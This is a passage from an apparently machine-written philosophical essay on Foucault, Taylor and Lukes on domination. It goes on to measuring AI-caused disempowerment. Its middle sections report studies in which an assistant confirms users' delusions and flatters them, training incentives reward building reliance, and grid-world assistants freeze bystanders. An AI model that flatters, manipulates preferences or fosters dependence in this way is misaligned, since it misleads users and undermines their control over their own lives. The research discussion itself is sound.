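
1. Write down the thesis about power and knowledge as strongly as the argument uses it.
2. Apply it to the criticism itself.
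3. Ask whether the criticism still gives a reader who has no sympathy for the critic a reason to believe it. If not, weaken the thesis until it does.
4. Check that the weaker thesis still supports the conclusion.

A critic might claim that AI systems now decide what counts as true. If they decide it for everyone, they also decide it for the critic, and a reader has no more reason to accept the claim than to accept a chatbot's denial of it. A weaker claim is that a few companies' systems choose most of the sources people consult. The critic can support this with usage records, and can consult other sources to see what the systems leave out. The weaker claim supports a demand that the companies disclose how they choose sources, but not the conclusion that people can no longer find anything out for themselves.

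## Whether calling something domination presupposes freedom, truth and real interests

A critic who says that a few companies choose most of the sources people consult is describing an influence. Calling this influence domination seems to imply that people would be freer or better off without it. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *Foucault on freedom and truth* (1984) that it does imply this, and concluded that Foucault could not describe domination while rejecting the ideas of freedom and truth on which the description depends.

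Domination is hardest to allege when the person has no complaint. Suppose Nadia, now twenty, has used a video service since she was twelve. Its recommender picks each clip by predicting what will keep her watching. She loves cookery contests and films of people restoring old furniture, neither of which she would have come across otherwise. She is content with her feed and says so. Does this amount to domination?

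### Taylor's argument

Taylor agreed with Foucault that power can operate without anyone intending it. Cincunegui (2015), in *Bienes ocultos. Verdad y libertad en Michel Foucault*, recounts Taylor's example of a doctor and a patient. Both think the relationship serves the patient's needs, but it is unequal, because the doctor is supposed to know and the patient badly wants advice. The patient also adopts the norms of the consultation and so cooperates without noticing. Nobody has to plan this. In a line Rothfork quotes in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Papers 2*, power as Foucault sees it "does not require a clearly demarcated perpetrator, but it requires a victim", in this case the patient.

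Taylor's argument starts from the victim:

1. Domination imposes something on someone.
2. An imposition thwarts desires, interests or purposes that matter to that person.
3. It must therefore make sense to imagine the imposition gone and the person able to pursue those purposes. This is the idea of liberation, and so of freedom.
4. When people help to impose something on themselves, it is still domination if an illusion secures their help.
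5. An illusion hides a truth, and learning the truth would help to lift the imposition.
6. Anyone who describes domination of this kind therefore relies on ideas of freedom and truth.

Patton's *Taylor and Foucault on Power and Freedom* (1989) illustrates how much must be at stake on Taylor's view. Someone who cannot get a favourite brand of soap powder loses very little, but being unable to visit family takes away part of a fully human life.

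Taylor wrote that power in Foucault's sense "does not make sense without at least the idea of liberation". His claim does not require that anyone will be liberated. A man serving a life sentence in a prison from which nobody escapes is still unfree, because anyone can say what he would do if he were released.

Taylor thought Foucault relied on these premises whenever he described how people take part in their own control. In Foucault's account of sexual liberation, for example, people who throw off old prohibitions believe they are escaping power, but they are accepting a picture of healthy, fulfilled sexuality that gives doctors and therapists a new hold over them. Taylor therefore calls Foucault's work "partly an unmasking". But Taylor also reads Foucault as holding that each system of power defines its own version of truth, and that people can only move from one system to another. If so,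 there is no truth independent of power for the unmasking to reveal.

This is why Taylor calls the theory incoherent and not just mistaken. If a man calls a banknote counterfeit but says there could be no such thing as genuine money, he makes the word "counterfeit" meaningless. Fraser had accepted much of Foucault's description of power and asked for a reason to oppose it. Taylor's objection is more basic, because he thinks the description already relies on the ideas that Foucault gave up.

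### Two limits to the argument

The charge of incoherence depends on how one reads the claim that nobody can escape from power into freedom. It may mean that every society contains power relations. Foucault certainly believed this, and it is compatible with saying that some people are less free than others. Or it may mean that no change could make anyone freer. Only this second claim makes the word "domination" meaningless, and Foucault's 1982 definition of power does not commit him to it, because on that definition the person subject to power still has several courses of action.

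The premise about illusion also covers fewer cases than Taylor needs. On Cincunegui's reconstruction, victims take part in their own subjection only because they are deceived. The inmate of the Panopticon is a counterexample, since he would still behave himself if he understood how the prison was designed. People also cooperate out of fear, out of habit, or because they need the wages.

When a critic does claim that people are under an illusion, Taylor is right that the illusion must hide something. Freyenhagen associates the effects of domination with people accepting power relations as if they were inevitable and fixed. Those people have a false belief about their situation, because the relations could change. A defender of Foucault who describes domination this way has accepted a notion of truth, though a fairly ordinary one.

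### Nadia and the premises

The recommender imposes something on Nadia only in a weak sense. The company chose her next clip many thousands of times, and nobody asked her at twelve how she wanted her tastes to develop. But she could skip any clip or close the app. Parents, friends and teachers also shape children's tastes without asking, so a critic has to show more than that the recommender influenced hers.

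It is harder to find a purpose that the recommender thwarts. The feed satisfies her wish to watch cookery contests, so the critic has to look at the rest of her life. Perhaps she is training as a nurse, watches until two in the morning and has failed an exam she badly wanted to pass, or perhaps she tells friends she wishes she could still get through a novel. In either case the premise holds, and the critic needs no theory about what she really wants, because she already has these purposes. But if she sleeps well, passes her exams and has no wish that the feed frustrates, on Taylor's argument it does not dominate her.

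Liberation is an awkward idea here too. If she deleted the app tomorrow, she would still love furniture restoration. Deleting it would remove an outside influence on her, but her tastes have become part of the person who would be set free.

She may still be under an illusion, such as believing that the recommender found tastes she already had, when the company had tested various kinds of clip on viewers her age and promoted whichever held them longest. The critic can find out whether this matters by telling her. The false belief was helping to keep her there if she is indignant and changes her habits, but not if she shrugs and goes on watching.

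The remaining case is the Nadia who has no thwarted purpose and no relevant false belief. Critics of productive power are especially concerned about people like her, because they think power has produced her contentment. But they cannot use Taylor's premises to say that anything is wrong.

### Lukes and real interests

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the British political theorist Steven Lukes argued that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. Robert Dahl had looked for power in decisions on which people openly disagreed. Lukes thought the most effective use of power is to prevent people from having grievances, by shaping what they notice and want until they accept their position or cannot imagine another. An observer who looks only at what people say they want will then find nothing wrong. Lukes therefore appealed to people's real interests,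 which he defined as what they would choose with relative autonomy, and in particular independently of A's power.

One of Lukes's cases came from Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Gary depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, whose reputation for power kept the issue off the town's agenda for years, though the company itself did little. Lukes argued that people would rather not be poisoned, at least if clean air does not mean losing their jobs, and that this holds even where nobody has complained.

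The example is persuasive because dirty air damages nearly everyone's lungs, whatever they believe about it. Nadia's real interests are harder to identify because they involve her tastes. If her real interests are what she would choose under better conditions, the critic has to describe those conditions. Suppose she spent a month without the feed and took up the guitar. She might have wanted to play all along, or she might just have been bored. If her real interests are instead whatever is good for her, the critic needs an account of a good life and has to explain to Nadia why her own account is worse.

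Many readers object that talk of real interests lets outsiders overrule what people say they want. Isaiah Berlin gave the classic warning in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that someone who claims to speak for another person's "real" self can bully that person and call the result freedom. In Nadia's case, the worry is that a regulator, a parent or a rival company could reorder her feed against her wishes and tell her that she would thank them if she were thinking clearly.

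The objection conflates judging what would be better for someone with having the right to impose it. A doctor may think a patient would be better off without cigarettes and still have no right to take them away. Similarly, a critic may believe Nadia would be better off with other habits and conclude only that somebody should tell her so, or that the company should offer her a choice of rankings.

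A critic can still abuse the diagnosis by treating Nadia's disagreement as further proof of how deeply the feed has shaped her, because then nothing she says can count against the theory. Lukes wanted outside evidence, and pointed to lower-caste Indians who converted to more egalitarian religions when they had the chance, although some observers had thought them reconciled to the caste system. The equivalent for Nadia would be evidence of what users like her do when they can easily turn the recommender off.

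In the second edition of his book (2005), Lukes said he had been wrong to define power as acting against people's interests, since power can also benefit those subject to it. He now held that his 1974 definition described domination, which is only one kind of power.

### Patton's reply to Taylor

Patton had made a similar complaint about Taylor, who uses "power" and "domination" interchangeably. For Patton, power in its plainest sense is the ability to do something, which he calls "power to". "Power over" is action on what others do, and it depends on "power to". A teacher who lacks the ability to control an unruly class, for example, cannot exercise power over it. Extractive power, a term Patton takes from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, is power over others that lets one party use and benefit from another's abilities, as a master does with a slave's. Patton defines domination as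 the effect of a stable and unequal system of this kind in which the weaker side can no longer reverse the relationship.

The company plainly has power over Nadia in this broad sense. To show that it dominates her, a critic would have to show that it captures some ability of hers and that she cannot reverse the relationship. The company might meet the first condition by selling her attention to advertisers. The second depends on facts such as whether she can reset her recommendations, or move to a rival service without losing touch with her friends. Her contentment does not settle whether either condition is met.

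Patton then considers the person on whom power acts. Taylor speaks of an imposition on someone who already has desires and purposes. Productive power also forms that person, and Patton points out that it can do so by creating a new category of person, with its own way of living and of being treated, as well as by training individuals. He cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's claim that multiple personalities, as a kind of person, were invented around 1875. When power has helped to form the desires themselves, Patton sees no hidden self to release. He asks of the liberation from ideas about sexuality that Taylor describes, "Who or what is being liberated here?" According to Wolf, Foucault thought the idea of release seems natural because people still picture power on a medieval model, as a superior's law.

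Patton instead understands freedom as what people are able to do and become. He calls this positive freedom, a term Berlin had linked with the wish to be one's own master. Taylor had argued in an earlier essay, *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*, that inner fears and false beliefs can make people unfree as surely as locked doors can. Patton agrees, but complains that Taylor discusses such obstacles as if they had no history. A man who rejects some of his ideas about how a normal man behaves usually does so because other people are already questioning masculinity and because he believes that things could be different. Genealogy can widen freedom in this sense by encouraging that belief.

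For Taylor, being free also means actually exercising control over one's life, which includes distinguishing the desires one values from those one would rather not have. Foucault, as Patton reads him, requires less, since people are freer when there is more they could become, whether or not they become it. If the service let Nadia look at the feeds of people with quite different histories, it might make her freer in this sense even if she never used the feature.

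This refutes the charge that Foucault had no idea of freedom, but it also confirms a good part of Taylor's argument. Patton still relies on the idea of greater freedom to describe domination, replacing Taylor's notion of liberation with "an increase in freedom in the full, positive sense". He also grants that the absence of interference remains the counterpart of at least some exercises of power over others.

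He says less about truth, and admits that Foucault's theory of knowledge would need another paper. He answers briefly that Foucault's complaint was that experts had no justification for presenting their claims about sexuality as truths about nature. Foucault never accused modern ideas about sexuality of distorting a true sexual nature. This answer requires Foucault to tell justified claims from unjustified ones, which raises Habermas's charge of relativism again.

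Patton's idea of freedom also has to be applied with care, because a company that sorts its viewers into four hundred marketing segments multiplies the kinds of person there are without making anybody freer. Patton recognises this and, following Hacking, places identities along a line from those that people can take up freely, such as membership of a religious sect, to those that agencies impose, such as "juvenile in moral danger". He says Foucault aims both to add possibilities and to separate them as far as possible from domination. An assessment of Nadia's case therefore has to consider domination as well as count what she could become.

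Schubert argues in *Freedom as Critique* that the usual defence of Foucault, which like Patton's draws on *The Subject and Power*, confuses several concepts of freedom. A person with several courses of action open to her may still be unable to criticise the influences that formed her, because people acquire that ability only if they are formed in a suitable way. Schubert concludes that institutions have to secure this ability. Nadia can skip a clip, but she may never have learned to ask why it was recommended. On this view, her lack of complaint would be stronger evidence that nothing was wrong if she had been to a school that taught pupils to analyse how recommenders work.

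### Connolly on what Taylor's ideals leave out

Taylor's conclusion is more historical than Patton sometimes suggests when he writes as if Taylor needed a fixed human nature. Foucault opens *Discipline and Punish* with the torture and dismemberment of Robert Damiens, who had slightly wounded Louis XV with a knife in 1757. He then quotes the timetable of a house for young offenders in Paris, whose day began at six in winter and five in summer. Taylor connects the change with a new moral concern to preserve life, meet people's needs and reduce suffering. He can accept that the new institutions also brought closer control and still judge them better than public torture and execution, which is the kind of comparison Foucault declined to make.

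According to *Foucault on Freedom and Trust* (2015), Taylor ends his essay by trusting in change that comes from people discovering who they are. "We have already become something", he writes, and questions about freedom arise for people with that history. He doubts that anyone can step outside the identity Western civilisation has developed. He also asks whether the aim Foucault proposed in his last years, to make one's life a work of art, is all that admirable.

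William Connolly, an American political theorist, questioned this identity in *Taylor, Foucault, and Otherness* (1985). He broadly agreed that Foucault's outlook encourages resistance while weakening collective efforts to improve modern life, but he thought Taylor had overlooked the drawbacks of his own ideals. Taylor's free person examines her desires, ranks them and takes responsibility for them. Connolly argued that some part of people never fits such an ideal, and that a society committed to it tends to treat whatever does not fit as sickness, vice or immaturity. He read Foucault's provocative style as an attempt to make readers feel this mismatch, which a more orderly argument might have hidden.

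The warning applies to Nadia's critics. Suppose she has no large projects, enjoys undemanding videos after work and doesn't care to rank her desires. Anyone who admires reflective, self-directed people may see her contentment as a sign that something is wrong, and may offer to teach her better viewing habits before finding out whether she has a problem. Lund and Teel's contrast between a "consumer" and an "agent" carries the same risk. A critic who uses an ideal of autonomy should be able to say how applying it would affect people who do not meet it.

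Connolly's objection still requires some comparison between better and worse. An ideal's exclusion of people matters only if they would fare better, or have more room to live as they are, in a society that pressed the ideal less hard. Taylor's followers can add that people often discover such exclusions through the same reflection that Connolly wants them to value less.

### What the charge cannot do without

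Anyone who calls something domination has to rely on a counterfactual, a statement of how things would go if something were different. It has to describe a situation in which the person would be better off or freer, and say in what respect. Suppose a critic insists that the recommender dominates Nadia, but also says that no change to the feed, the company or the law would leave her better off or freer in any respect. The word "domination" would then seem to add only disapproval to the claim that the recommender has influenced her, as the weather and her native language have.

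The counterfactual must be capable of being true or false, so the critic needs truth in at least that ordinary sense, whether or not anybody is under an illusion. The life it describes can still involve power, and the person need not want that life now or be able to achieve it soon. Measures of disempowerment also rely on counterfactual comparisons, and they need a starting point, which is hard to choose when the recommender has formed the wants Nadia would use to judge it.

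A critic can call something domination without assuming a fixed human nature. The critic can rely on purposes that Nadia already has, such as passing her exams. Taylor's appeal to a shared history and Patton's appeal to what people could become do not require one either. Patton needs only a being that can act in more than one way. Even the argument about Gary rests on medical findings about lungs, which further research could correct.

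Real interests fall between the two. A critic can do without them when the feed thwarts one of Nadia's purposes, or keeps her watching because of a belief she would give up if she knew more. If she has no such purpose or belief, the critic must either defend a view of what is good for her or show that the company has closed off things she could have become. A critic who can do neither should drop the charge of domination. A narrower complaint may still hold, for example that the company experimented on a twelve-year-old's viewing habits without asking her parents.

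## Choosing a baseline when AI changes what people believe and want

Suppose a critic says that the video service has taken away some of Nadia's control over her own life. Like the charge of domination, this claim needs a comparison. The critic could judge her situation by what she wanted at twelve, by what she wants now, or by what she would want if she knew how the recommender worked. Instead of her wants, the critic could count how many different things she can still do. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions, and each relies on a view about whose judgement counts or what is worth having.

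Choosing a baseline is easier when only a person's circumstances change. A man who has £10 stolen still values money as he did before, so he can say how much worse off he is. Nadia has no such fixed measure, and someone who consults an AI assistant every day may not have one either.

### Distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) carried out the first large-scale study of disempowerment in ordinary conversations with an AI assistant. The assistant was Claude, made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person in any of these directions.

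Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the area is degraded scrubland when it actually shelters endangered species. Without distorting the facts, it might instead pressure the person into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about. Or the person might understand the facts and want to protect the forest but, short of time, submit a public comment drafted by the assistant that misstates their position.

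A change in behaviour or the loss of a skill is not disempowerment by itself. Sharma and colleagues do not think that people who can no longer navigate by the stars are disempowered if they have GPS. Deferring to someone is not disempowerment either, unless it leads the person deferring to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that conflict with their own values.

This definition measures beliefs against the facts, and judgements and actions against the person's own values, meaning lasting principles rather than passing preferences. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover these values for themselves, and that an assistant which substitutes its judgement for the user's risks disempowering them, even when this is well intended. This standard is normative, though many people will agree with it. Someone who thinks moral questions have right answers, and that a good adviser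 should give them, may see no loss when an assistant talks a user out of a cruel opinion.

The definition is also hard to apply, because a transcript seldom shows the user's values. The study therefore mainly measures disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could disempower someone. Sharma and colleagues compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls prescriptions and knows more than the patient. Every visit carries that potential, but whether the patient loses anything depends on what the doctor does.

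They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with Clio, a tool that lets researchers study patterns without reading individual users' chats. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly an issue, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each kind of potential. For example, an assistant that confirms a delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. If the rating was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Finally, the models summarised the conversations and grouped similar ones.

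On a test set, over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" counts as agreement when the human chose "mild". The filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

Anthropic published a summary of the study with rates for each level. The last column of the table converts the percentages in the paper.

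| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varies by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

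Users generally took an active part, asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?" and usually accepting the answer. Claude distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with users, and much less often by inventing facts. When users said they were being followed or had a divine mission, it replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

How much actual distortion is found depends heavily on the baseline. For actions and value judgements, the main sign is regret, as when a user sends a message that Claude wrote and later says "it wasn't me". This test relies on the user's later judgement, so it misses users whose values have changed permanently, because they feel no regret. The finding of no distorted value judgements could therefore mean that there were none, or that the people concerned were content with their new values. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too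 low, partly because people who regret taking advice may never go back and tell the assistant.

They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that an action or a value judgement had actually been distorted, but above average where people had adopted false beliefs, which most of them went on believing.

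So a user's approval at the time is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. High ratings don't show that something has gone wrong either, since people also like good advice, and those who rate conversations may not be typical. In the same sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

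Training assistants on such ratings might reward disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores an assistant's answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used the preference model to choose among up to 32 answers to each. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as those picked without it, so the preference model did little to encourage or correct the problem.

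### Judging by the preferences a person started with

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, avoids the problem of unknown values with a mathematical model in which the person's initial preferences are given. The AI in the model can only give advice. Such a system looks safe because people can ignore its advice, but they may get out of the habit of doing so. Oberman's example is a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later cannot find the way alone.

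The model tracks reliance, written ε, which is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each message can increase it:

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε(now) + η × (1 − ε(now))

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0, reliance rises from 0 to 0.10 after one message and to 0.19 after two. The second increase is smaller because less independence remains.

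Oberman's index of disempowerment is the value that a person, as they were before the advice, could have secured alone, minus the expected value of what they do with the advice. Oberman judges both values by the preferences the person had before the advice.

Suppose Leo has five free evenings a week. By his initial preferences, an evening of cello practice is worth 2 points and an evening of television half a point. Without an AI assistant, he could practise every evening and score 10. After months of chatting with an assistant that suggests relaxing, he practises on three evenings and watches television on two. This scores 6 + 1 = 7, so the index shows a loss of 3 points.

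But perhaps Leo's preferences have changed too, and an evening of practice is now worth 1 point to him and an evening of television 3. By these preferences his present week scores 3 + 6 = 9, while five evenings of practice would score only 5, so he has gained 4 points. The two calculations score the same week and differ only in the preferences they use. Oberman's model does not cover the second calculation, because it deals with growing reliance and leaves changes in what people want to later work.

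The index has three parts, which help show where a loss comes from. Suppose Leo has missed so many rehearsals that his quartet has replaced him, and the best week he could now have by himself is worth 9, a loss of 1 from changes in his situation. He also now follows advice so readily that the worst possible adviser could hold him down to 6, a further loss of 3 in what he can guarantee for himself. With his actual assistant he gets 7, which is 1 better than that worst case, so we subtract 1 as credit to the assistant. The total loss is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

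The credit raises a question about what power is. If an assistant always tells Leo to practise, as he would have done anyway, he scores 10 and the index is zero. But if he has come to follow 30% of its advice without thinking, he could no longer protect himself were it to start giving bad advice. Oberman still counts this as lost control, citing the republican idea that people are unfree when someone else *could* interfere with them at will. A critic who cares only about how Leo's life goes will look at the index, while one who thinks nobody should depend on another's goodwill has to look at what Leo can guarantee for himself.

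The model also shows how an assistant could come to build reliance even if its makers mean no harm. Suppose training rewards it for approval, and reliant users approve more readily. In one of Oberman's examples, a flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 points now because it is slightly less useful. It also raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points of approval in every later round, with each round counting for 95% as much as the one before. The added approval totals about 0.097 over a conversation of 15 rounds, which is too little to make up for the initial loss, but about 0.102 over 16 rounds, which is enough. Ending conversations earlier would remove the incentive to flatter in this example, though the exact threshold depends on invented numbers.

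Even if preferences don't change, someone has to decide when to measure the initial person's abilities. Oberman admits that the comparison is always with what the person could do at the start, even though unused skills fade. Suppose Leo would manage only 6 points if he gave up the assistant today, because he has forgotten how to plan his own week. With the assistant, he has 3 points fewer than he started with, but 1 more than he would have without it today. If a company compared its product only with what current users can do without it, the product would look better the more skills those users lost.

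### Counting what a person can bring about

Another approach is to ignore preferences and measure how much difference people's actions make. AI researchers call this empowerment and define it by the mutual information between actions and outcomes, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

Suppose someone has four actions, chooses each equally often, and each leads reliably to a different outcome. Knowing the action then tells you which of four equally likely outcomes will occur, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. If someone else locks some doors so that the four actions lead to only two outcomes, still equally likely, the figure falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If every action leads to the same outcome, the figure is zero, however much the person likes that outcome, because their choices make no difference to it.

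Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used this measure to study people whom an assistant is not trying to help. They built small grid worlds in which a user and a bystander each walk towards goals, sometimes with boxes and walls in the way. An AI assistant can move the boxes and learns to help the user. The bystander counts as disempowered if its empowerment is lower with this assistant than with one that acts at random.

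They trained assistants on two objectives. One was to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other was to work out the user's goal and help the user reach it. For each set of abilities, the table gives the share of 100 randomly generated layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
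| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants with more abilities did not always cause more harm. When they could freeze the bystander, the result depended mostly on their objective. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant already assumes random movements when it estimates the user's empowerment, so it has less reason to stop them.

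Using a random assistant as the baseline is a choice. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it would not help the user. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission. The bystander is worse off than with an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes move the box by accident, but no worse off than with an assistant that did nothing. A critic who says the trained assistant wronged the bystander must therefore also hold that it should have helped. In the last row of the table, random behaviour presumably includes some freezing, which makes the standard easier to meet.

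In a further test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Weighting the two equally is also a decision about fairness, and the researchers say the data do not determine what the weights should be.

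Counting outcomes appeals to critics of productive power because the count does not depend on wants that an AI system may have shaped. But it gives every outcome the same weight. If Leo gives up the cello but gets a television with 64 channels, he gains up to 6 bits from the channels. Oberman rejects empowerment as an index of loss because it does not measure what people can achieve by their own standards. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online forum post, describes someone to whom an AI gives a remote control for the whole universe, with no labels on the buttons. That person can bring about an enormous range of outcomes but has hardly any power.

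That post also warns against using the spread of AI as a measure of lost control. If everyone uses AI to write their code, they may have lost control of it or just be getting more done. The post suggests giving the people who approve an AI's decisions some cases they ought to reject, to see whether they notice. This would test whether their approval makes any difference, although somebody must still decide which cases those are.

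### How each baseline goes wrong

A critic therefore has at least four baselines to choose from:

| Baseline | What counts as a loss | Value judgement involved | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial self | Doing worse by the preferences held before using AI | Earlier wishes have authority over later ones | It freezes people as they were |
| Present self | Doing worse by the preferences held now | Nobody else may overrule what a person now wants | It ratifies manipulation |
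| Informed self | Doing worse by the preferences the person would have if they knew the facts | Wishes based on mistakes count for less | It invites paternalism |
| Range of options | Being able to bring about fewer outcomes | Control is worth having, whatever it is control over | It ignores which options matter |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show what happens when developers build these choices into a system. A therapy chatbot might learn what a user called Charlie approves of at the start, and try to satisfy those preferences from then on. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. His initial preferences are a good basis for judging whether someone led him away from what he cared about, but a bad one for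 judging whether he has grown.

It can also be hard to say what the initial self wanted. *Moral Change or Noise? (2025)* studies people's choices about who should receive a donated kidney and finds that some people's moral preferences changed significantly over time. Some of this change may have been real development and some inconsistency. If Leo's answers vary from week to week before he has used an assistant, a later difference of the same size is no evidence that the assistant changed him.

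Using the present self has the opposite fault. Bob, another user in Carroll and colleagues' paper, does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him such material scores −100 the first time, by his original preferences. It also changes him, so each further showing scores +100 by his new ones. A system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him whenever there are more than two rounds. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

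Still, there are good reasons to listen to the present self. For example, Alice might ask her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, then later tell it to forget that and order a burger. If it refuses, it follows an instruction that Alice no longer agrees with, and the present Alice goes hungry as a result.

Judging by what a person would think if better informed seems to avoid both faults, since Charlie and Bob might each think differently if they knew more. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose a cautious version, under which an AI system must not increase the factual errors behind people's preferences. They exclude moral disagreements from this rule. They had earlier found that students' preferences about education changed once someone corrected the students' mistaken theories about learning.

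But knowing the facts often doesn't settle what someone would want. Leo could learn that the assistant suggested television because reliant users give higher ratings, and still prefer television. Someone who insists that a *really* informed Leo would go back to the cello is telling him how to live rather than correcting his beliefs. The idea of real interests raised the same difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* faces a mild form of it, because it used one Claude model to classify whether another had confirmed a false belief. That is fairly safe when a user claims to be a time traveller, but less so when a user calls their partner manipulative, because neither model has the information to determine whether that is true.

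Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI system should serve. Some allowed influence that people would object to. Others were so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing. One rule allowed influence only when it was unambiguously desirable, which is rare when a person's earlier and later selves disagree.

### Which changes to accept

In the same paper, Carroll and colleagues give a more general reason why no formula will settle the choice. The numbers in Bob's case can stay the same while the story changes so that the influence looks desirable. Bob might, for instance, dislike vegetables and come to love them after his assistant has served them a few times. His earlier self objects and his later self approves, as before, but few people would call this manipulation. The difference lies in the content of the change and how it came about,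 neither of which appears in the scores.

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far and how fast a system may change someone's preferences, compared with a reference case that depends on the setting. For a teaching system, the reference could be what a human tutor would have done, since pupils are supposed to change. They also say that "no intervention" doesn't work as the reference when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For example, a woman who has learned to expect little for herself may need some influence before she can want more.

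Limits on speed are only a rough guide. A person can change their mind in an afternoon for a good reason, such as learning that their employer has been dumping waste in a river, while a flatterer can take years to change someone's mind. Kanwal and Tran would combine these limits with other tests, including whether the person endorses the outcome when looking back. In that last test, the person judging the change has already been changed, so the limits on influence are needed to prevent a system from producing the endorsement itself.

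A claim of disempowerment is strongest when it holds under several baselines. The user who sends a message that Claude wrote and then says "I should have listened to my own intuition" probably did badly by both their earlier and their current preferences, and would hardly have sent it if they had known the outcome. A critic can say this without a theory of the user's true self. Leo's case is weaker because he lost something by his old preferences but not by his new ones. To call it a loss anyway, a critic has to argue that his old preferences deserve priority, perhaps because he formed them over years of playing with friends, while the new ones came from a system that gained from his reliance.

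The critic also needs a record of the old preferences. People who have changed often misremember what they used to want, and by the time anyone suspects a problem, most users may have had the assistant for years. Researchers can address this by asking people about their aims and testing their unaided skills before they start using a system, then comparing them over time with similar people who don't use it. *Who's in Charge?* could not do this because it looked at each conversation separately. It can show what kinds of exchange put a person's judgement at risk, but not whether that person would have chosen a different life without them.

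## Stating a claim about diffuse power so that evidence could refute it

Comparing people before and after they start using an AI system can support a critic's claim only if some possible result would have counted against it. Many claims about power without a holder seem to fit any result. A critic can often restate such a claim so that evidence could refute it, but must first decide what kind of claim it is.

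### Three readings of "power is everywhere"

Foucault wrote in *The Will to Knowledge* that power is everywhere because it comes from everywhere. Readers can take this as a definition, a generalisation about societies, or advice to researchers.

Under Foucault's 1982 definition, a father who reads his daughter a bedtime story exercises power, because he acts on what she does. This makes "power is everywhere" true by definition, so no observation could refute it. A definition can only be judged by how useful it is, and we learn little about bedtime stories or prison inspections from one that covers both.

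The generalisation might be that in every modern institution, routines of watching, ranking and recording change how people behave. A researcher could refute this by finding schools that had abolished marks and reports but whose pupils still behaved just like pupils elsewhere.

The advice is to study everyday routines as well as the person in charge. We can judge advice by whether it leads to discoveries or wastes time, but it is neither true nor false.

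A writer can go wrong by defending one reading of a claim and then relying on another. Suppose someone says that AI assistants shape everything their users write. Asked for evidence, they reply that every tool, even a pencil, shapes what people do with it. A few pages later they conclude that people who use assistants are all starting to write alike, which is a factual claim that needs samples of writing to support it.

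### When every observation fits

Suppose a factory installs cameras. If the workers speed up, a follower of Foucault can say that power has disciplined them. If they cover the lenses, the follower can say that power always meets resistance and that resistance is never outside power, as Foucault held. If nothing seems to change, the follower can cite a remark quoted in *Foucault's new functionalism* (Brenner, 1994) that people tolerate power only if it hides a substantial part of itself. Each remark is plausible by itself, but together they can account for anything the workers might do.

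The philosopher Karl Popper objected that Alfred Adler's psychology could explain opposite actions equally well. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life to save the child. Popper argued that Adler's theory could explain both acts by the men's feelings of inferiority. The theory therefore gave no reason to expect one act rather than the other.

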